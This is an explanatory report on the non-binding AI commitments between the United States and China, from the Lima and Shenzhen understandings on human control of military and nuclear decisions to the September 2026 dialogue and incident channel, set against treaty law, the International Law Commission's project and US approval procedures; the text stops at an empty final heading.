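# Non-binding AI commitments between great powers: ratification, institutions and verification

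## What the great powers have promised each other about AI

Non-binding AI commitments are promises about artificial intelligence that governments make to one another but are not legally obliged to keep. The United States and China have exchanged several since 2023, on subjects such as human control over nuclear weapons and warnings about serious AI incidents. Larger groups of states have issued similar declarations at international AI summits. The United States and China have no AI treaty with each other, so these promises make up most of what they have agreed on the subject.

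The newest promise comes from Shenzhen, in southern China, where President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met for about an hour on 19 November 2026 during the leaders' summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

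Bessent's descriptions of the agreement during the interview differ in scope. His first covers any military decision. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone that picked out a single truck and fired on it without anyone approving the shot would break a promise about any military decision, but it might be consistent with a promise about major operations if an officer had ordered the operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* similarly asked whether one approval would be enough for a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

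VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China did publish a readout, its own account of the meeting, which the US need not have agreed to, but its language on AI was much more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This wording does not mention limits on military systems, so it is compatible both with everything Bessent described and with Xi having agreed to nothing about weapons.

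If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding between Trump and Xi is a political, or non-binding, commitment: a promise that governments mean to keep but that creates no legal obligation. A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend international law to govern, whatever its title. No text on military AI came out of Shenzhen, so the understanding is not a treaty. Ratification is the act by which a state confirms internationally that a treaty binds it, usually after approval at home. Without a treaty there is nothing to ratify, and no legislature in either country has had to take a position.

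Institutionalisation and verification can still strengthen a political commitment. Institutionalisation gives a promise regular meetings, assigned staff, procedures, a budget or a body that outlasts the people who made it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitment. The Shenzhen understanding has no visible sign of either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would first have to agree on which operations count as major.

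### From Geneva to New York

Talks between the United States and China on AI began under President Joe Biden, who agreed to them with Xi Jinping at a meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. By their separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology sector. The two governments never announced a second session.

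Biden and Xi made a more substantial promise six months later. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said their countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. Both governments included the nuclear sentence, in matching words, in their published accounts. The 2026 Shenzhen promise covers a far wider range of military activity, but the evidence for it is one official's description in a television interview. A weakness of the Lima statement is that it included no procedure by which either side could check the other.

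Official talks on AI lapsed after Lima. *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), published on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, relayed a Reuters report of 4 September 2026 that the two governments were preparing AI talks for the middle of the month. Reuters described the talks as the first formal bilateral meeting devoted to AI since Trump's return to office. Asked on 7 September to confirm the plan, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI. The gap between the Geneva meeting and the next one was 28 months.

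Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 falls inside that interval. Its main institutional result was an agreement between Trump and Xi to set up a Board of Trade, a bilateral body that works on mutual tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods. The Beijing summit's record on AI is thin. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the Beijing and Washington summits jointly with an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks, but does not specify what each contributed. The published wording dates from September.

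The preparatory meeting took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, so the AI talks had moved from the diplomats who held them in 2024 to the officials who run the trade relationship. Bessent told reporters afterwards only that the two sides had focused on trade and AI and had agreed to meet again, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

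At a briefing four days later, China's Commerce Ministry spokesman, He Yadong, said that He Lifeng and Bessent, as the two countries' lead officials, had held their "first dialogue" on AI within the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported. The Geneva talks, held under the previous US administration and with different lead officials, had also been a first dialogue on AI between the two governments.

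### The two texts of September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House released a fact sheet on the results late on Friday night, and Beijing published its own text on Saturday. The two governments issued no joint document. The table shows the AI passages of both texts as reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a repost of an International Business Times story.

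| Point | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
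| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The passages run in the same order, and most of their phrases are identical. It looks as if officials negotiated a single draft and each government then substituted its own nouns. This makes the September promises harder to deny than the Shenzhen one. If Washington denied having agreed to an incident channel (a fixed line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident), Beijing could point to the White House's own fact sheet.

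The most visible difference is in terminology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but Beijing's text uses "AI" throughout. Taken literally, the American term would narrow the subject considerably, since researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A channel for incidents involving such systems would not cover a present-day AI agent that had broken into a company's network. Nobody in Washington appears to intend that reading, because Trump uses the term for the whole technology. Still, anyone writing procedures for the channel will have to define what it covers, and the two governments have started from different terms.

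The difference between "established" and "agreed on the establishment" matters less than it might seem. On the American wording the dialogue already exists; on the Chinese wording the two sides have agreed to create it. Both texts call the November meeting the "next exchange", which implies that the New York talks were the first. But the status of the dialogue did confuse people. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the mechanism would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested that the reporter ask the competent Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

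The two governments also worded the meeting date differently: the White House's wording was "by November" and Beijing's was "in November". A meeting in late October would have fit only the White House's wording. A meeting in the last week of November would fit Beijing's, and also the White House's if "by November" includes the month itself, as most people would take it to. A meeting in December would fit neither.

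Neither passage defines an incident, sets a date for opening the channel or names the officials who would run it. Berkowitz noted on the day that it was unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The dialogue commitment is only to "exchange views", so any conversation on the subject would fulfil it. Neither passage limits what American or Chinese developers may build.

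*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described Beijing's statement on the visit as a single page with little detail. The statement did include one related promise, that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries. The AI dialogue is on the trade side, and the Associated Press reported no connection between it and the memorandum, though a rule about military AI might seem to belong with military crisis communications.

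That week, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and together guard against misuse of the technology, while Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### What happened in November

Each government made known what it expected from the next round, and their expectations only partly overlap. China's came through Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had very little time in September and so left the specifics to November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduced the account's list of likely subjects. The governments would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, beginning with what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents a government must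 report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. They would also place AI in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

Bessent gave the American version on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a repost of a wire story, also quotes him as saying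 that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

Both lists contain incident warnings, but only Bessent's includes pre-release testing and only Yuyuan Tantian's includes penalties for failing to report. The phrase about human judgment expresses much the same idea as a presidential agreement on armed force that Bessent described ten days later. As of 17 November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

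The presidents then met during a dispute over chips. On 16 November the Trump administration announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad, and on 17 November Beijing warned of countermeasures. Bessent insisted afterwards that competition would not affect the understanding on military use. Trump's comments were friendlier to regulation than usual but no more specific. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, and Fox News reported him as saying that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. There are at least three American descriptions of the conversation, plus Xinhua's, and only Bessent's is about military use.

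The dialogue had not yet taken place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*, is the only one to give the exact date. It said the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism, with several rounds of contact over the agenda and participants. It described the September timetable more loosely, as a promise to meet in the fourth quarter. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published in the Chinese business press on 24 November, said only that the next dialogue was scheduled for November.

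It is unknown whether the meeting took place. News searches in English and Chinese up to early December 2026 found no report of it. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, since the two governments could have met quietly or moved the date without saying so. The evidence is a little stronger than usual here because the trade side of the relationship publicises its meetings. The Board of Trade's agriculture group held its first session in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry had issued an account of it by the 25th, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). In September the same ministry took four days to describe the AI talks in New York. At that pace, an account of a meeting on 27 November would have appeared by about the start of December. If the round was postponed beyond November, both governments missed the only date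 they had published.

Trump and Xi's next chance to meet is the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, which Trump will host at his golf resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to UNN's *Russia will be represented at the G20 summit in the United States* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of 2026. AsiaOne lists two pending items for it, both commercial: final approval of the tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

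### The declaration by the United States, Russia and China

On the day of his meeting with Xi, Trump also met with Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin together, and the three issued a "peace declaration". Unlike the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, the declaration is a written text that all the governments involved accepted. The three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable. They also pledged to pursue United Nations reform, increase fuel supplies and uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. They did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

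The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin appears to contain no commitment on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* describes its contents in some detail but mentions AI only in connection with Trump's separate talk with Xi. The article is not the full text, so the declaration may still mention AI in passing. However, a promise by all three powers about AI and nuclear command would have been news, and the same article quotes an arms-control expert asking for more than rhetoric on nuclear weapons.

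Putin told a news conference that the document set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level.

### The wider declarations

Since 2023, larger groups of governments have also made promises about AI at two series of summits. One began at Bletchley Park, in England, and deals mainly with civilian AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started the other, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), in The Hague. None of the texts in the table creates a legal obligation.

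| Declaration | What the signatories promised | United States | China | Some other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | To identify the risks of the most advanced AI together, build a shared scientific understanding of them and meet again | Yes | Yes | UK, France, India, Japan, EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To link national AI safety institutes and work towards thresholds for severe risk | Yes | No | UK, France, Japan, EU |
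| Paris, February 2025 | To make AI open, inclusive, safe and environmentally sustainable, and to narrow digital divides | No | Yes | France, India, Japan, EU |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To widen access to AI and share tools through voluntary platforms | Yes | Yes | India, UK, France |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | To use military AI responsibly, with humans remaining accountable | Yes | Yes | UK, France, Japan |
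| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | To keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use and keep AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No | UK, France, Japan |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | To affirm human responsibility for AI weapons, with clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing | No | No | UK, France, Germany |

The row for Seoul in May 2024 combines a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU with a longer ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU supported. The thresholds come from the ministerial statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Russia is absent from all the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and REAIM texts.

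The United States and China both endorsed three of these seven entries: Bletchley, New Delhi and the first REAIM text. All three are general. The Bletchley Declaration says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but its signatories undertook only to study the problem and keep talking. Great-power support for the REAIM texts fell as they became more practical. Both countries endorsed the 2023 call, only the United States endorsed the 2024 blueprint, and neither endorsed the A Coruña text, which only about 35 of the 85 countries present supported.

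China and the United States seem readier to give assurances about human control to each other than to a conference of smaller states. In September 2024 China declined to endorse the REAIM blueprint, which included language on human control over nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi affirmed that principle with Biden in Lima. Both powers stayed out of the A Coruña declaration in February 2026. Nine months later, according to Bessent, their presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. Disagreement over substance therefore cannot fully explain why either government stayed out of a conference text.

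The Trump administration has made that preference explicit. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. A private understanding with Xi is consistent with this position because it creates no rules that an international body could apply to American companies.

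Beijing uses more cooperative language about AI. In its readout from Shenzhen, it called for greater coordination to manage AI safety risks, and Chinese officials regularly say that the United Nations should have a central role. On 25 November, six days after Trump and Xi met, China and the Netherlands issued a statement backing stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a proper role for the UN, according to UDN's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI*. The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit, and China has endorsed none of the REAIM declarations since.

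## What makes an agreement legally binding

None of the AI promises between the United States and China went through the usual steps for making a treaty. Most of the rules for those steps are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties, including China and Russia. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, but accepts much of its content as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

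### From negotiation to registration

A treaty begins with negotiators who have authority to act for their states. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have that authority from their office. Anyone else, including a treasury secretary, normally needs a document called full powers. The negotiators agree on a text and sign or initial it to show that it is the authentic version. Their states don't yet have to carry it out unless they have agreed that signature is enough to bind them.

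When a state signs a treaty that requires ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The state does not yet have to comply with the treaty itself. If two states sign a treaty for the return of looted paintings, the state that holds them may keep them in its museum while its parliament deliberates, but it may not destroy them. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, so it has this Article 18 duty unless it has since given notice that it will not join. A state can give notice with just a letter, as the United States did in May 2002, when the George W. Bush administration told the UN Secretary-General that the country would not join the International Criminal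 Court and that the Clinton administration's signature of the court's statute therefore created no obligations.

The state then ratifies the treaty by exchanging a formal instrument with its treaty partner or depositing one with whoever keeps the treaty's records. The vote in a national legislature, which newspapers often call ratification, only authorizes this step.

The treaty then enters into force on the date its text sets or when the conditions in its text are met. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force in February 2011, when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification ten months after their presidents had signed it. A treaty among many states usually enters into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified it, and even then it binds only those that have consented to it.

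Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, they cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it. If the United States promised by treaty to warn China of serious AI incidents, and Congress then refused to fund the office that would send the warnings, failing to send them would still be a breach.

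As a last, clerical step, Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, but the treaty is still binding. Registration also does not turn a political text into a treaty, since one government can submit a document without the other's consent.

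### Unratified treaties can bind

An unratified agreement can still be legally binding, because states can agree that signature alone will express their consent. Kenya and Somalia did this in an April 2009 memorandum of understanding about their maritime claims, which was to enter into force on signature. Somalia's parliament voted to reject the memorandum that August, and Somalia later argued before the ICJ that it had no force without ratification. The Court ruled in 2017 that the memorandum was a valid treaty and had become binding on Somalia when its minister signed it.

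The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline through a memorandum of understanding, which their negotiators signed in Geneva in June 1963. It took effect that day without a Senate vote. So the title of the memorandum on military crisis communications that Washington and Beijing promised in September 2026 won't determine whether it is legally binding.

A text can be ratified and still not be legally binding. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025), a study for the UN's International Law Commission, cites a 2012 ruling by Greece's highest administrative court on a statement by euro-area governments about financial support for the country. Greece had ratified the statement, but the court found that it was not binding because it contained no mutual commitments or means of enforcement, and the governments did not appear to have intended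 it to be binding.

### How courts decide

Disputes over a text's legal status usually reach international courts because one government tries to enforce a document that another considers merely political. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued an unsigned press communiqué. It included a line that the ICJ should resolve their dispute over the Aegean Sea continental shelf, and Greece relied partly on that line to bring the case to the Court. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978) the judges accepted that a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement. They looked mainly at its terms and the circumstances in which the governments had drawn it up. They concluded that Turkey had been willing to consider going to court jointly with Greece but had not committed itself to letting Greece sue alone.

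The same test produced the opposite result in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994). The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha in December 1990. Bahrain's minister told the ICJ that he had never thought he was making a legally binding agreement, and that his country's constitution would not have allowed it. The judges found it unnecessary to consider what he had intended, which means a foreign minister can bind his country without meaning to. In the passage that Forteau singles out, they reasoned that the minutes listed commitments as well as recounting the discussion.

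Forteau argues that the Court has since widened its inquiry. In its 2018 judgment on Bolivia's claim that Chile had to negotiate access to the Pacific, the Court looked for an intention to be bound, and said it could infer one from all the evidence if the text did not express it. It found no such intention in a declaration signed by both countries' presidents. He also finds that courts do not presume that a text is binding or that it is non-binding, and that they do not apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, which would assume the disputed point that the text is a treaty.

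The case closest to the present ones involved China, which refused to take part. In 2002, China had signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). When the Philippines began arbitration over the sea in 2013, China argued that the declaration obliged the signatories to settle their disputes only by negotiation, which would have ruled out arbitration. The tribunal rejected this argument in its 2015 award on jurisdiction. As Forteau recounts, it found that the declaration mostly reaffirmed duties the states already had, and that the word "agree" appeared only once, in a promise to work towards a future code. The tribunal also considered what China had said about the text. In 2000, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had described the code then under negotiation as a political document, not a legal one.

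By these standards, the September 2026 texts on an incident channel are probably a political commitment, though the case is not entirely clear. In the wording quoted by ChinaTechNews, both governments agree "to establish" something specific, which is firmer than reaffirming a principle. But each government published its own unsigned version, with no clause on entry into force or settling disputes, and the sentence appears beside a promise only to exchange views. A line stating that the texts were not legally binding could have removed the doubt. The Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East–West declaration on European security, uses formal language and the word "agree", but it also states that it is not eligible for registration under Article 102. Forteau notes that lawyers generally treat it as non-binding for that reason.

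### Promises by one government alone

A government can also bind itself without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the *Nuclear Tests* cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The ICJ ruled in December 1974 that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound. No other state had to accept them or give anything in return. The Court then declined to decide the dispute because the two countries had obtained what they wanted.

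Read broadly, that ruling would make many of the statements presidents give to reporters legally binding, but the ICJ has applied it sparingly. In 1986 one of its chambers held that a remark by Mali's president to a news agency did not legally bind Mali towards Burkina Faso, pointing out that the two states could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one.

The same reasoning weighs heavily against the Shenzhen understanding on military AI having any legal effect. Bessent described a mutual promise, which Trump and Xi could have made binding in an agreed text. The promise is also vague in scope, whereas the French ministers had announced the end of an identifiable series of tests, and radiation detectors could show whether the tests had stopped.

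### What happens after a breach

A state that breaks a treaty commits an internationally wrongful act. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, it must stop the violation and make reparation for the injury it caused. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often apply them as customary international law.

The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal breaches of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, meant to push the wrongdoer back into compliance. It must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the wrongdoer complies. In 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States withheld notifications and missile-test data that it owed under the treaty, and called these steps lawful countermeasures.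 Separately, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to a bilateral treaty to suspend or terminate it if the other party commits a material breach.

Breaking a political commitment is not a wrongful act in itself. The other government can claim no reparation and gains no right to suspend a treaty, so it can respond only with steps that were already lawful, such as cancelling a meeting, expelling diplomats, publishing its evidence, tightening its export controls or dropping its own commitments under the deal. Lawyers call these unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Diplomats use "countermeasures" both for retorsion and for responses that would otherwise be unlawful. Beijing's warning of countermeasures against the American chip rules of November 2026 could have meant either, depending on whether the steps it had in mind would break an obligation, for example under trade law.

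Binding and non-binding agreements differ less between great powers than this account suggests. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States, China and Russia do not generally accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. A breach of a future AI treaty would probably never reach a judge unless the treaty included a clause sending disputes to a court. The treaty would still affect which responses to a breach were lawful and how a state could withdraw. New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, whereas either president could renounce the Shenzhen understanding without notice, even in a social media post.

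### The International Law Commission's project

Governments now use non-binding agreements so heavily that the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, is trying to clarify how they work. It took up the topic in 2023 and appointed Mathias Forteau of France to lead the work. A UN funding crisis shortened its 2025 session, so it did not debate his second report in full until May 2026. On 5 June it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

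The International Law Commission's central provision makes an agreement's legal status depend on what the participants intended. If they have not stated their intention, a reader has to establish it case by case from a range of elements considered together. Forteau had also proposed that an express statement by all the parties that the agreement is or is not binding should be "sufficient" to identify their intention. The Commission limited this to statements in the agreement itself that it is not binding, and changed "sufficient" to "normally sufficient". Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, his statement as chair of the drafting committee, explained that other clauses might contradict the disclaimer. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, gives a clause on settling disputes as an example. Santalova, who assisted the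 Commission's Russian member, also reports that members disagreed over whether a disclaimer creates a presumption.

The draft conclusions cover only written agreements, so they appear to exclude the Shenzhen understanding, which has no written text that anyone outside the two governments knows of. They could cover the September texts if two separately published versions count as one written agreement. Fife said the commentary is also meant to deal with documents that one participant regards as non-binding and the other does not.

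Under the Commission's definition, a non-binding agreement creates no rights or obligations "as such". The qualifier leaves room for indirect effects, since a non-binding text can help a court interpret an existing treaty or contribute to customary law. Santalova writes that members were more doubtful about whether a state that had relied on such a text could later use it to stop the other state from changing position.

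The International Law Commission is far from finishing the project. It has still to settle the list of elements that show intention, and it has hardly begun work on indirect legal effects. It is due to discuss both in 2027. The Commission issued its final report on the 2026 session on 14 September, and governments were due to start debating it on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*. The result of the project will not bind states. Many governments insisted on this because they value the flexibility of non-binding agreements and did not want new rules to reduce it.

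### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a text binds tells a reader little about how much it demands. The political scientists and lawyers Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal proposed a fuller description in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). They rate international commitments on three dimensions:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds states and exposes their conduct to scrutiny under international law.
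- **Precision** is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each can be high or low independently of the others. The table applies them to two US-China AI commitments, one AI treaty and one arms-control treaty. The ratings are judgments, and a reader could reasonably place several one level higher or lower.

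| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Low: the governments agreed to create it, in separate unsigned texts | Low: no definition of an incident, no opening date, no required content for a warning | None |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Low: the presidents affirmed a "need" | Low to moderate: it names one decision, but leaves "human control" undefined | None |
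| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | High for its parties, once in force | Low to moderate: broad principles, which each party carries out by measures it considers appropriate | Low: a conference of the parties reviews national reports, and no court rules on disputes |
| New START, while in force from 2011 to 2026 | High | High: 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, with detailed counting rules | Low: a joint commission of the two governments handled disputes |

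The nuclear statement rates slightly above the incident channel on precision because a government could already violate it. A country that let software order a nuclear launch would plainly have broken the promise made in Lima. The promise to open an incident channel has no date, so it is much harder to say what would break it, short of a government renouncing it.

The Council of Europe's convention legally binds its parties but leaves them a great deal of choice. For example, each party decides whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or to address the risks from those companies in other ways. The convention does not cover national defence, so even if every country ratified it, it would add nothing to the Shenzhen promise about military AI.

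The framework gives little weight to verification that the parties carry out themselves. Abbott and colleagues class US–Soviet arms-control treaties as high in obligation and precision but low in delegation, and New START belongs in the same category. It had one of the strongest verification systems in arms control, with each side allowed up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. These inspections barely count as delegation because the inspectors worked for the other party, not a third party. This is a serious omission for promises between the United States and China, which seem unlikely to hand much authority to an outside body.

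### Is an agreement either law or not?

Some international lawyers object to treating obligation as a matter of degree. Jan Klabbers, in *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996), argued that law can be more or less specific and more or less demanding, but cannot be more or less binding. "Soft law" is the usual name for commitments that supposedly lie between treaties and politics. Klabbers thought the category unnecessary because courts end up treating such texts either as law or as something else. Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) similarly argues that states choose between binding contracts and non-binding pledges. It treats how deeply an agreement changes behaviour and how it monitors performance as separate choices, which a single scale from soft to hard would mix up with the choice of legal form.

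*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defends the idea that agreements can be legally binding to different degrees. A state can accept a legal obligation and then weaken it with reservations, escape clauses or wording so loose that almost any conduct satisfies it. Two treaties with the same legal status may therefore constrain their parties very differently.

Klabbers and Raustiala make the stronger case that a provision is either legally binding or not. The judges in the Aegean and Doha cases had to answer yes or no, and the International Law Commission's draft conclusions also sort agreements into two groups. A single document can still contain both binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova mentions two regional codes of conduct on maritime crime, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment, that are non-binding by their own terms except for one provision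 each, on mutual assistance in the first and on consultations in the second. The United States and China could copy this arrangement and make only the duty to consult after an AI incident binding.

The reply by Abbott and Snidal is more persuasive about what a government has to do, and Raustiala's separation of legal form from monitoring supports much the same conclusion. If Washington and Beijing defined a reportable AI incident, set a deadline in hours and gave named officials a duty to answer, their channel would be more precise than the Council of Europe's convention. It could also have regular joint reviews. A text that neither country ratified and that created no legal obligation could include all of these terms.

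## How a promise enters national law

To turn the US–China incident channel into a legal obligation, a government would have to take it through a domestic approval procedure, which international law leaves each state to design. In the United States, the choice of procedure determines whether a third of the Senate can block an agreement, a majority of either house can block it, or the president can approve it alone.

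### The American routes

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do, usually to mean an agreement made under Article II of the Constitution, which lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". With all 100 senators present, 34 can defeat a treaty. If the vote succeeds, the president decides whether to ratify. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) point out in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* that this is the only procedure for international agreements that the Constitution specifies. Presidents now seldom use it. By the paper's count, Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and Barack Obama about five. Donald Trump sent five in total during the first three and a half years of his first term.

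Most of the United States' binding international agreements are executive agreements, which do not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for Article II treaties. Some get their authority from an Article II treaty already in force. For a congressional-executive agreement, ordinary majorities of both houses authorise the deal before or after it is negotiated. A sole executive agreement relies on the president's own constitutional powers.

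Courts have never precisely defined the president's Article II powers. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settled claims against foreign governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, a briefing for Congress updated in September 2026. The State Department has gone well beyond claims, citing Article II alone as the authority for a security agreement with Ukraine and a joint US–Ukrainian reconstruction fund.

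| Route | Who must approve | What it can cover | Legally binding between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Almost any subject | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities of both houses, before or after the negotiation | Whatever Congress authorises | Yes |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Matters within the president's own powers, whose limits are disputed | Yes |
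| Political commitment | The president or an agency | In practice, any subject | No |

An AI incident channel could probably be a sole executive agreement, since the 1963 hotline with Moscow took effect without a Senate vote. A binding version of the Shenzhen promise on military AI would be harder to adopt this way. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without either an Article II treaty or further legislation. Lawyers could argue about whether a duty to involve a human being in military decisions limits armaments or only regulates their use, but a president can avoid that dispute by making a political commitment instead.

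### What Congress has to be told

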